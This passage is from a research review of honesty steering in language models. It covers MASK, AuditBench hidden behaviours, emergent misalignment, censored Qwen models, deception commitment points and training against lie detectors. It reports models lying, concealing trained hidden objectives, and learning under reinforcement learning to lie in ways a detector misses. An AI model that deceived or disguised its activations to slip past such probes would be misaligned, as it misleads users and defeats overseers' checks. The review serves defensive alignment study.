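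The researchers tuned each method on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. This probably inflates the scores only a little, because there were so few settings to tune. A bigger limitation is that MASK was the only benchmark, so it is unknown whether the schedule harms general ability. The schedule also beat LoRRA, which scored 28.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 29.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B, but this comparison covers only honesty.

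### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

Herbster and colleagues steered only one layer and studied which tokens need steering. Their work covers larger models (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B) and more kinds of dishonesty than the earlier studies, and it is the best evidence so far that honesty steering can work.

The model itself writes both the honest and the deflecting answers to the 50 training scenarios, so the steering vector is based on the model's own lies. The activations are averaged over each answer, and a logistic regression finds the flat boundary that best separates the honest averages from the dishonest ones. The steering vector is perpendicular to that boundary. On Llama it is nearly the same as the plain difference between the honest and dishonest averages, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers. On Qwen, where the honest and dishonest answers overlap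 more, the mean is 0.80.

The advantage of the classifier is that it supplies a boundary as well as a direction. Call a token's position along the honesty direction p, and the position of the boundary m. Tokens with p below m look dishonest. Herbster and colleagues compare three ways of computing the new position p′:

- Uniform steering moves every token by the same amount: p′ = p + αg, where g is the gap between the honest and dishonest averages.
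- Target-projection steering moves tokens below the boundary to one fixed position: p′ = s. The target s is the honest average plus α standard deviations.
- Mirror-projection steering moves tokens below the boundary by a multiple of their distance from it: p′ = p + 2α(m − p). With α = 1, a token lands as far above the boundary as it was below.

Both selective methods leave a token alone if it is already on the honest side. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 2.5, the uniform push αg is 4, and the mirror method uses α = 1. Two tokens then end up here:

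| Starting position | Uniform | Target-projection | Mirror-projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (looks dishonest) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 (looks honest) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three methods move the dishonest token across the boundary. Only uniform steering also moves the honest token, which ends up further past the boundary than the dishonest token does after correction.

The strengths that worked best on Llama, all applied at layer 26, were much higher than in this example. Uniform steering used α = 4, which pushes every token by four times the gap between the averages. Mirror-projection steering also used α = 4, which is no longer a reflection because a token lands seven times as far above the boundary as it started below. Target-projection steering used α = 36, which puts its target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. The standard deviation describes averages over whole answers,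 which vary much less than single tokens do, so this is less extreme than it sounds. Still, a token at the target is far from the middle of the honest answers. Selective steering changes fewer tokens than uniform steering, but it may still change each of them a lot.

### Getting a model to own up

The first test uses 112 prompts like those in training. A system prompt instructs the model to hide a mistake, and a user asks about it. A second language model then scores the answer from 0 (confident deception) to 100 (full disclosure).

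Llama's honesty score averaged 93 when it was told to be honest and 24 when it was told to deceive. With the instruction to deceive still in place, target-projection steering raised the score to 77, uniform steering to 75 and mirror-projection steering to 62. On the judge's scale, 60 to 75 means partial disclosure, so Llama typically revealed part of the truth under mirror-projection steering. Coherence fell from about 94 to between 87 and 89. On Qwen, uniform steering worked best, raising honesty from 31 to 80, while target-projection steering raised it to 66 and mirror-projection steering to 54.

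These scores slightly overstate how well the steering worked, since Herbster and colleagues also used them to choose the layers and strengths. But a check that didn't rely on the judge gave a similar result. They compared the sentences in the steered answers with those the model wrote when told to be honest, and the match was closest at layers 23 to 26, around the layer with the best judge scores.

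The point at which steering starts matters a lot for deployment. The scores above come from steering every token, including those of the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the answer, most of the effect disappeared, and the three methods scored 38 to 42 on Llama and 39 to 47 on Qwen.

They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts writing. If so, much of the benefit in this test comes from making the model less likely to follow its operator's instructions. That is useful when the operator wants a cover-up, but it again raises the concern that steering weakens legitimate instructions too. Steering would also lose some of its effect if switched on partway through an answer, because the model would already have processed the prompt without it. To get the full effect, the operator would have to reprocess the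 whole conversation with steering on.

### What the steering cost

Herbster and colleagues measured general ability at the same settings that produced the honesty gains, which many steering studies fail to do. Their tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to everyday requests. A win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval means no loss in quality.

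| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 50% by definition |
| Mirror-projection | 78.9% | about 42% |
| Uniform | about 69% | about 9% |
| Target-projection | 65.8% | about 9% |

A win rate of 9% is terrible. If an operator left uniform or target-projection steering on at these strengths, the model's ordinary answers would lose to the original model's about nine times out of ten. Of the three methods, only mirror-projection steering looks tolerable on Llama, and it improved honesty the least.

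Target-projection steering is selective, yet surprisingly it did as badly as uniform steering. This is because its classifier was trained on honest and dishonest answers about past mistakes, and not on ordinary text. On Llama, the tokens of ordinary answers lie near or below the classifier's boundary, so the method treats many of them as dishonest.

In the earlier example, target-projection steering moves an ordinary token at −0.1 to 2.5, just as it would a blatant lie, but leaves a token at 0.1 unchanged. Mirror-projection steering moves the token at −0.1 only to 0.1 with α = 1, and to 0.7 with α = 4. Because mirror-projection shifts shrink toward zero near the boundary, a misplaced boundary does much less harm than it does with target-projection steering.

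On Qwen, target-projection steering lowered MMLU scores by at most about 0.6 points, which supports this explanation and suggests that the method doesn't always fail. But a developer can't know in advance which kind of model they have. A sensible precaution is to run ordinary conversations through the model first and count how many tokens fall below the boundary. Herbster and colleagues list where to place the boundary as an open question.

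Steering did not measurably slow the model when it handled one conversation at a time. The unsteered model took 60.9 milliseconds per token, and the steered versions took 60.6 to 61.3. The selective methods also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than uniform steering, which got much worse after small changes to these settings.

A separate test used longer conversations, with 20 scenarios in which a simulated user asked about a failure over five turns and pressed harder whenever the model minimised it. Some scenarios came from real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. All three methods kept the model honest throughout, with coherence close to that of the honest model. The model repeated itself most under uniform steering, while under mirror-projection steering it did so about as little as the honest model without steering. Repetition grows in every condition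 because a longer conversation contains more to repeat. Five turns may be too few to reveal problems, though. In ten-turn conversations that used a vector for compassion instead of honesty, the model gradually lost coherence under uniform steering but not under the selective methods.

### Honest answers or evasions

Herbster and colleagues tested the models on MASK with the same vector, layer and strengths as in the first test. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target-projection, 77.1% with uniform and 75.5% with mirror-projection steering. Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. Since they didn't tune anything on MASK, these gains are evidence that the vector works on unfamiliar lies. The best result cuts Llama's dishonesty by about 60%, compared with the roughly 15% that Anthropic's researchers got from steering. The gains were largest on items about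 well-known facts or facts given in the prompt, and smaller on those that ask for made-up statistics.

What the model did instead of lying is less clear. Herbster and colleagues describe their score as the fraction of honest answers, but it is probably MASK's usual score, which counts anything other than a lie in the model's favour. If it counted only honest answers, an unsteered Llama at 53.6% would have beaten every model in the main results of Ren and colleagues, where none was explicitly honest on more than 46% of items.

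On that reading, target-projection steering reduced the lies from about 46 to about 19 in every 100 items. The roughly 27 items that were no longer lies may have become honest answers or evasions. They may also have become items where the model has no stable belief, if the vector was also on during the neutral questions and made the answers less consistent.

The two methods with the highest MASK scores on Llama also ruined ordinary answers, which is a bit worrying because a muddled reply that commits to nothing doesn't count as a lie. Muddled replies can't explain all the gains, since mirror-projection steering did little damage and still gained 22 points, and target-projection steering gained 15 points on Qwen with almost no loss of capability. But a model can evade a question fluently without losing capability, so these results don't rule out evasion.

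Other evidence suggests that at least some of the gain comes from honest answers. In the disclosure scenarios, where leaving out the facts counts as dishonesty, a model that had only learned to avoid answering would have scored badly, yet all three methods raised the score substantially. In the tests by Góral and colleagues, unsteered models scored 14% to 28%. If those scores counted every answer that wasn't a lie, the models lied on at least 72% of items, more than Grok 2, which had the highest rate that Ren and colleagues list, at 63%. It seems more likely that Góral and colleagues counted only explicitly honest answers, in which case their steering did produce more of them.

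Steering probably turned some lies into honest answers and others into evasions, in unknown proportions. Publishing the share of explicitly honest answers alongside the share of lies would show how many of each there were. Leaving evasions out of the calculation would not. If steering turned 20 lies into evasions for the model imagined earlier, with 40 lies and 40 honest answers, the honest share of the remaining answers would rise from 50% to 67% without any additional honest answers.

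### A deception game, hidden behaviours and a misaligned model

In MASK and the disclosure scenarios, the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Herbster and colleagues also tested the vector in settings where the reason comes from the rules of a game or from the model's training.

One experiment used a text version of the game Among Us in which language models play every role. Two impostors sabotage a crew and have to talk their way out of suspicion in group discussions. Nobody tells the impostors to lie, but it is hard for them to win any other way. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate on Llama from 49% to 95% with target-projection steering and to 80% with mirror-projection steering. The win rate also rose well above the baseline on Qwen.

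However, an impostor can also lose by playing badly, so Herbster and colleagues left uniform steering out of this test. They argue that the selective methods have no measurable effect on capability, but their own benchmarks contradict this for target-projection steering on Llama. The 95% figure may therefore partly reflect poor play, and the 80% figure is more trustworthy. The result also illustrates a side effect of steering. A player who asks a model to be the impostor wants it to lie, so an always-on safeguard would spoil the game.

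On AuditBench, the honesty vector of Sheshadri and colleagues made their AI investigator less successful at finding hidden behaviours. Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator their own vector instead and tested it on two groups of AuditBench models, which had learned their hidden behaviours from synthetic documents and then been adversarially trained not to admit them. With their vector, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original vector.

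That is a large improvement. The comparison without steering matters because outperforming a tool that does harm would not show much on its own. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new training scenarios and the selective steering, but their comparison changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Neither this uncertainty nor the loss of general ability matters much for an audit.

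The last test involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the share of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. They then steered it with the vector from the original model. The MASK score rose to 79.4% with target-projection steering and 74.6% with mirror-projection steering, within two points of the scores the same methods reached on the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

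It makes sense that honesty recovered further than general behaviour did, because a model can recommend a reckless investment without being dishonest, and an honesty vector would not prevent that. Judging by this one experiment, developers who use honesty steering to make a corrupted model safe can expect about half the problem to remain.

More encouragingly, a vector from a trusted model still worked after someone else had fine-tuned that model. Herbster and colleagues also write that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but their experiment can't show this. A vector at 60° to the new direction would still have half its length along it, and a high enough steering strength could hide the difference. Measuring the angle between the old vector and one computed from the fine-tuned model would show whether the direction had rotated. They are more cautious in their blog post, where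 they give about 60% confidence that such vectors survive realistic fine-tuning.

### Steering at the point of commitment

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so it may be possible to steer them at the moment they decide to deceive. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for that moment in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

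In five test situations, a model can gain by deceiving someone, but no prompt asks it to. In one, a model playing cards can misstate which cards it has put face down. In another, it guides someone through a maze and earns money for every instruction. The others involve an investment adviser on commission, a seller of a defective used car and a job candidate who could invent a better offer. The program running each situation has a record of the hidden cards, the shortest route or the real offer, so it can label deception automatically. The labels are imperfect because any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

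To find the decisive sentence, Merrill and Srivastava cut off the reasoning after different sentences, had the model continue 50 times from each cut, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If 15 of 50 continuations are deceptive when the cut comes just before a sentence, and 40 of 50 when it comes just after, the estimated probability of deception rises from 0.3 to 0.8. They call any rise of more than 0.3 a commitment juncture.

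Such junctures appeared in 58% of the deceptive reasoning traces of R1-Distill Qwen-7B but only 16% of those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, usually a little past the middle of the trace. A method that relies on detecting a sudden decision would therefore miss most of the deception in GPT-OSS-20B, where the probability tends to rise gradually or start high.

Merrill and Srivastava then searched for attention heads that influence the decision. This is their largest improvement on the approach of Li and colleagues, who chose heads by how well a probe could read them. Merrill and Srivastava took pairs of continuations from the same point, one deceptive and one honest, and estimated how much less likely the deceptive sentence would become if a head's activations were replaced with those from the honest one. They ranked the heads by this effect in the card game and kept the smallest group that at least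 halved the sentence's probability. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, the group contained 32 heads, about 4% of the total.

Swapping in honest activations at the chosen heads also made deceptive sentences less likely in the other four situations, by 31% to 77% depending on the model. Doing the same at random groups of heads of the same size mostly had an effect below 15%. So the chosen heads have some causal role in deception beyond the card game.

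The swap requires an honest continuation to copy from, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The researchers also ran a more practical test, adding a steering vector at those heads. For R1-Distill Qwen-7B, they computed the vector by averaging the difference between honest and deceptive activations over many decisive sentences in the card game. In each of the five situations, they chose ten points just before a commitment where the rate of deception was high, and steered only the first 50 tokens from there. The average rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, and it fell in every situation.

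An 11-point drop is modest, and the model still deceived more often than not. Merrill and Srivastava see it as a lower bound, because the model could return to deceiving once the steering stopped. They may be right, but longer or stronger steering could also damage the reasoning, and they didn't measure the intervention's effect on other abilities.

A deployed system would also have to recognise these moments as they happen, without running 50 trial continuations for each sentence. The best classifier for R1-Distill Qwen-7B reached an AUROC of 0.755 on a situation it had not seen in training, and the best classifiers for the other three models reached 0.70 to 0.73. Since decisive sentences are rare in a long chain of reasoning, such a detector would raise many false alarms and still miss some decisive sentences.

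## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning on models that conceal what they know

Some models conceal information because they were trained to. Their prompts contain no instruction to lie that steering could weaken, and a developer may not know what they are hiding. Two studies compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on such models. Steering did badly in one and fairly well in the other. Herbster and colleagues have since argued that the bad result came from a poor vector and a poor choice of layer, not from a weakness of steering itself.

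### Anthropic's dishonest models

Anthropic's November 2025 study covers five settings in which models lie. In three of them, the models were explicitly trained to lie. The rules barred the honesty methods from using training data specific to those settings. If developers already knew that a model was hiding a preference for one supplier's products, they could train it to admit that, but they would learn nothing about how to deal with undiscovered lies.

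*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarises the study, reports average honesty rates across 32 dishonest models. The models were honest 27% of the time without any intervention, and 52% of the time after being fine-tuned to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception. The best result, 65%, came from adding an honesty prompt to the fine-tuned models.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), steering did worse than prompting or fine-tuning. The steering vector came from a single pair of answers, which the paper reprints. A system prompt casts the model as "Parenting Navigator", an adviser on child development, and tells it to play down parents' worries about their children's health. The user then asks whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The model admits this in one answer and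 denies it in the other.

A single pair gives a noisy vector. But unlike in the usual method, both answers here come after the same system prompt, so the difference between them can't simply encode whether someone told the model to deceive.

Herbster and colleagues report that this steering reduced dishonesty by about 15%. If that is a relative reduction in the average, the share of dishonest answers fell from 73% to about 62%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 48%, and fine-tuning with an honesty prompt to 35%.

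Models trained to lie may not actually be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that existing models of this kind often fail the basic requirement that the model verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Only the first is a lie, and honesty methods can't be expected to correct the others. If some of Anthropic's models had this problem, it would have lowered every method's scores, so it doesn't explain why steering scored lower.

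Fine-tuning a model for honesty, like steering it, may not fully stop it from misbehaving. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes *Spilling the Beans*, which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. Afterwards, the model's answers under questioning revealed almost perfectly whether it had a hidden objective, while the original model never admitted to one. But the fine-tuning didn't stop the model from pursuing the objective. Similarly, honesty steering left about half of the misaligned answers in place in the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

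### Questions that Qwen models dodge

To avoid relying on models trained to lie for an experiment, Casademunt and colleagues used models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false claims about them. Sometimes they answer the same questions correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

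The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. For each question, they collected facts that an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, mentioned repeatedly, and had a different model verify them. This gave more than 1,500 facts. The tested models then answered each question ten times, and a judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and checked which facts it mentioned or contradicted.

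Casademunt and colleagues call this rating an honesty score, although strictly it measures truthfulness. It is evidence about honesty only to the extent that the models know the answers. Qwen3-32B seems to know most of them, since ten of its ordinary answers to a question, taken together, correctly covered about 69% of the facts.

They tried two honesty vectors. One came from Anthropic's Parenting Navigator pair. The other came from 306 pairs in which the user tells the model to give either accurate or false information, and the model makes the same true statement in both cases, for example that the largest mammal is the blue whale. They averaged the activations for each instruction and took the difference between the averages. On the ten tuning questions, the two vectors raised the honesty score by similar amounts, but only the one from factual statements reduced the number of lies, so they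 used it in the main test.

The alternatives ranged from a single sentence to retraining:

- The honesty instruction was a system prompt, such as one telling the model never to lie, mislead or withhold facts.
- The worked examples were 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, placed before the real question.
- Plain-text completion dropped the chat format. The model had to continue a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" has just dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it.
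- Refusal removal erased from the weights a direction linked to refusing harmful requests.
- Honesty fine-tuning used conversations about unrelated subjects in which the user asks whether the previous answer was fully honest and the model gives a truthful assessment.

The table shows the honesty score and the share of responses that contradicted at least one fact. Qwen3-VL-8B is a smaller model that also handles images.

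| Method | Qwen3-32B score | Qwen3-32B responses with a lie | Qwen3-VL-8B score | Qwen3-VL-8B responses with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Honesty instruction | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Refusal removal | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Plain-text completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
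| Worked examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |

On Qwen3-32B, steering beat both the honesty instruction and honesty fine-tuning by about 7 points, and it reduced the share of responses containing a lie by about a third. This reverses the ranking in Anthropic's study. Readers could easily miss this result because the paper's abstract recommends fine-tuning, worked examples and plain-text completion and doesn't mention steering.

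Steering was much less useful on the smaller model. The model's score rose by 9 points, but the share of responses with a lie didn't fall. Instead, refusals dropped from 17.6% to 9.7%. Steering apparently made this model more willing to talk about the censored topics without making what it said much more reliable. In a deployed product, that could be worse than refusing, because users may believe a false answer instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

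Honesty fine-tuning was clearly the best method on the smaller model. Ten pooled answers per question contained 73% of the facts after fine-tuning, compared with 40% under steering and 26% without any intervention. The training data didn't contain these facts, so the model must already have had the information, and steering left much of it hidden. On Qwen3-32B, pooled answers contained 85% of the facts under steering and 86% with worked examples, so an auditor who can ask the same question many times would have learned almost as much by choosing steering.

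Steering might do better with more careful tuning. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two layers, at half and three quarters of the model's depth, and two strengths, because stronger steering noticeably damaged the text. They also steered only the generated tokens, at least with the Parenting Navigator vector. In Herbster and colleagues' disclosure test, steering the prompt's tokens as well made a large difference. Steering the prompt might matter less here, where it contains an innocent question and no malicious instruction.

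Worked examples and plain-text completion were also tested on much larger models. They raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15.3 to 76.9 and 82.6, respectively. Both methods also worked on MiniMax-M2.5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, although worked examples helped Qwen3.5 less. Casademunt and colleagues did not test steering or fine-tuning on these models because the models were too large for them to run. No method brought any model up to GPT-4.1 mini's score of 94 on the same questions.

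### More honest or just worse at hiding things

An intervention can make a model reveal more without making it more honest, by disrupting the concealment behavior it learned in training. Several results suggest this happened with the Qwen models.

The clearest case is the worked examples, where the honesty score still rose notably when the truthful answers were replaced with random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness. The researchers suspect that filling the model's context with earlier conversation weakens its censorship training, which may have covered mostly single questions. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and began to fall at 32.

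Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset not focused on honesty, also made the answers more truthful. The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but used answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. The gain may therefore have come from something in the original answers, perhaps a more Western outlook, which would have little to do with honesty, and not from fine-tuning itself. Data written to encourage honesty still worked better than Alpaca, so this effect doesn't explain all the gains from fine-tuning.

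*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a related negative result on the same 90 questions. Researchers trained models on an unrelated task, such as guessing an author's sex, with true final answers in some versions and false ones in others. Training changed how the models handled the censored topics, but the change was the same whether the answers were true or false. A study that used only true answers could easily have presented this change as a gain in honesty.

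As a control for steering, Casademunt and colleagues added random noise to the activations at the same two depths. Noise can sometimes make a model reveal hidden information, but here it had so little effect that they left it out of their main results. That makes it less likely that the steering vector worked just by disturbing the model. The control would be stronger if the noise had exactly the same length as the steering vector.

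Within each of the 306 pairs, the model's statements are identical and only the user's instruction differs, so the vector can't contain anything about the content of a lie. The vector still removed about a third of the lies on Qwen3-32B on questions where nobody asks the model to lie, which it should not have done if the disobedience objection were right. As in Luikham's experiment, part of what the model computes when told to be accurate seems to affect its answers even without the instruction. It is harder to say whether that part is best described as honesty or as a habit of writing like an encyclopaedia.

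### Asking the model whether it lied

Both studies also tested ways of detecting lies without changing the answers, and a simple method did well in both. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, asking Anthropic's models to classify their own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking a model fine-tuned for honesty raised it to 0.88. Probes and honesty steering vectors did worse.

In the censorship study, the models judged their own answers as if another model had written them. The table compares this method with asking directly whether the last answer was inaccurate or biased, and with a linear probe trained on the 306 pairs. It shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing scores 50%.

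| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judging the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model judging the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

A model will state a falsehood about Tiananmen Square and then mark the same text as false when it appears to come from someone else. Asking for a confession worked much less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The wording of the question matters a great deal, so a developer who tried only confession might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know it was lying.

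The probe results fit the earlier evidence that detection and control are different problems. The probe and the main steering vector came from the same kind of data. On Qwen3-32B, the probe was the weakest detector, flagging 43% of truthful answers as deceptive, but steering worked well. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was nearly as good as the model's own judgement, but steering didn't reduce the share of responses with a lie. (The study computed the two directions differently, by logistic regression for the probe and by subtracting averages for the vector, which may explain some of this.)

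The labels leave out ambiguous cases. Casademunt and colleagues counted an answer as truthful only if it scored above 50, mentioned most of the facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful only if it failed on all three. They report that other definitions give similar results, but a deployed detector would also have to classify the answers in between.

### A reduction of 60% or 15%

In *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, Herbster and colleagues report that their steering cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with the 15% cut they attribute to Anthropic's steering. They credit much of the gap to better contrast data for computing the vector and a search over every layer for the best place to add it.

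The 60% reduction is their best result, from target-projection steering on Llama-3.3-70B, which also made ordinary answers much worse. Mirror-projection steering cut the lies by 47% and did far less damage. On Qwen3.6-27B, the three methods cut the lies by 35% to 42%. It is fairer to say that their steering removed between a third and three fifths of the lies, which is still at least twice the figure for Anthropic's steering.

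Uniform steering with the same vector cut lies on Llama by 51%, so most of the advantage must come from the vector, the layer, the steering strength, the model or the task rather than from steering selectively.

There is decent evidence for the first two. On AuditBench, the vector from Herbster and colleagues more than doubled the discovery rate of the original vector. The original acted at layer 40 on Llama, well past the peak near layer 26. On Qwen3.6-27B, the best layer was about halfway through the model. Steering did well on Qwen3-32B, where half depth was one of the two positions that Casademunt and colleagues tried. Models from the same family needn't have the same best layer, but one would expect this pattern if a fixed choice of half depth suits Qwen and not Llama. The tuning results also support the claim about data, because only one of the two honesty vectors, the one built from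 306 pairs, reduced the number of lies.

The tasks differ just as much, however. A vector that weakens the model's obedience to the prompt can remove many lies on MASK, but it should have less effect in Anthropic's three settings, where the models were trained to lie. AuditBench also tests trained concealment, but it scores whether an investigator finds the hidden behaviour over a whole investigation, and one unguarded answer may be enough for that. Scores for single answers and for several answers together can differ considerably. In the censorship study, steered Qwen3-32B averaged 59.5 points for a single answer, but ten answers together revealed 85% of the facts.

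Percentage reductions in dishonesty are also hard to compare when the starting rates differ. Anthropic's models were dishonest 73% of the time on average, compared with 46.4% for Llama on MASK. The lies that remain in a setting where nearly every answer is dishonest may be much harder to remove than those a model tells under mild pressure.

Anthropic's steering result probably understates what a well-tuned vector can do. But the comparison with 15% doesn't show that steering is better than fine-tuning, because the MASK experiment compares a steered model with an unsteered one. On Anthropic's settings, fine-tuning with an honesty prompt removed about half of the dishonesty, in the same range as the MASK results. The obvious experiment is to compare the vector of Herbster and colleagues with an honesty prompt and honesty fine-tuning, using the same models on Anthropic's five settings, and to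 measure general ability for all three.

### Putting the vector into the weights

Uniform steering can be identical to changing the weights. Since h′ = h + αv adds the same vector at every token, it has exactly the same effect as a constant term (a bias) in that layer's output. A developer can make uniform steering permanent by storing αv in the model, without training, and will get the same gain in honesty and the same side effects. This doesn't work for selective steering, because the vector it adds depends on the token.

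*Representation Tuning* (2024) trains the honesty vector into the model instead of adding it at inference time. The method finds candidate vectors from contrasting true and false factual prompts, picks promising layers from plots of the activations, and steers the model to see which layers and strengths have the largest effect. It then fine-tunes the weights with a target defined on the activations, so that the activations move along the vector without steering. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the difference between the model's text and the desired text. LoRRA, which Ren and colleagues tested on MASK, also fine-tunes toward a target defined on the activations.

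One stated advantage of tuning is that it avoids adding a vector to every token, but this saves very little computation, since steering didn't measurably slow down Llama-3.3-70B. A more interesting possible advantage is that the tuned model would be more robust, because training can adjust many weights together while penalising damage to the text. Tuning did change the model's answers more than steering did. That may partly be because a suitable amount of training is easier to find than a suitable steering strength, and the result doesn't show which method reduces general ability less for the same gain in honesty.

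Another approach does the arithmetic on the weights themselves. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, then adds the difference to the original:

w′ = w + k(w₊ − w₋)

The original weights are w, those of the two copies are w₊ and w₋, and k sets the strength. Changes that both copies share, such as a drift towards the style of the training data, cancel in the subtraction. In a sycophancy test that added misleading hints to the questions, the share of correct answers rose from 66% to 76%, and accuracy without the hints stayed the same. Activation steering with a similar effect on sycophancy lowered accuracy. Giving in to a hint despite knowing the answer is close to lying, so this result is promising for honesty, although the experiment didn't test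 honesty directly.

Preventative steering, from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, adds a vector to a model's activations only during training. The paper computes vectors for unwanted traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on support conversations in which the staff agree with everything customers say. This would normally make the model more sycophantic. If the developer adds the sycophancy vector during training, the model already behaves sycophantically, so training changes the weights less. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the sycophancy disappears.

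The developer steers towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, but the released model runs without the vector, so steering doesn't distort its activations. The traits stayed near their original levels and MMLU scores stayed roughly flat, although steering at a single layer didn't always remove the whole trait. The paper's traits don't include lying about known facts, and preventative steering can't help with dishonesty that a model already has. It would suit a company that is about to fine-tune a trusted model on data it can't fully check.

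### Training against a lie detector

If a probe can recognise lies, developers could use it during training to reward the model for answers that pass, but the model might learn to lie in ways the probe misses. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested this in *Avoiding AI Deception*, starting from the observation that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations can identify 95–99% of deceptive responses.

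Both outcomes occurred, depending partly on how many lies the detector caught and on the strength of KL regularisation, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers usually add this penalty to stop a model's language from deteriorating during reinforcement learning. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of deceptive answers from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When the penalty was weak, almost all the models' answers were lies that the detector missed. When it was extremely weak, the answers became repetitive and formulaic because training had found a minimal pattern that got past the detector.

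The penalty presumably helps because the original model was fairly honest and the detector could recognize its lies, so answering honestly requires a smaller change than disguising the activations. If so, the penalty would help much less with a model that starts out dishonest, such as a censored Qwen.

Steering at inference time avoids this risk because the model doesn't adapt to a vector added after training. Representation tuning and LoRRA don't fully avoid it. They train activations to align with the honesty direction, and a model might learn to do this without changing its answers. Developers who use these methods should check the result with behavioural tests such as MASK rather than a probe along the same direction.

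A similar problem could arise if a company kept training a model with its honesty vector switched on. If the reward favours pleasing answers and the vector makes the model blunter, training could change the weights to cancel the vector's effect. The safeguard would then stop working even though the vector itself had not changed. Preventative steering relies on the weights compensating for a vector in this way. Companies would therefore be wise to add an honesty vector only after the last round of training, and to test it again whenever the weights change.

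### Cost, access and durability

An honesty prompt is the easiest of these methods to try, and the only one available to every customer of a closed model. It makes each request longer, by a negligible amount if the prompt is one sentence but by more if it includes 16 worked examples. Plain-text completion is less practical for a product than one would expect from its scores, because the continuations often drift into further examples of questions that a "Chinese AI" would evade. This would confuse customers, though it is acceptable for an auditor.

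Fine-tuning takes less computation than its reputation suggests. Casademunt and colleagues used at most 5,000 examples per dataset, usually for a single pass, and did most of the training on one H100 GPU. An honesty vector needs far fewer examples (between one and a few hundred pairs in these experiments), but it also needs a search over layers and strengths for each new model. If the search covers every layer and tests general ability at each setting, it could easily take more computation than a short fine-tuning run.

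Steering has a real advantage in how easily an operator can change it. The operator can lower the strength for a novelist, raise it for a medical service, and switch it off within seconds if something goes wrong. Undoing fine-tuning means restoring the old weights, although this is easy if the training went into small add-on weights that the operator can detach. Honesty prompts are just as easy to change, but a hostile operator can also remove them.

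Later fine-tuning might weaken a model's honesty training, just as fine-tuning on ordinary chat data weakened the censorship training of the Qwen models. A steering vector is stored separately from the weights, so new training can't erase it, and Herbster and colleagues found that their vector still worked after narrow fine-tuning on bad financial advice. They note, however, that their tests may have changed the weights much less than the full round of post-training a company does between model versions.

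## Audits of capability, coherence and unrelated behaviour

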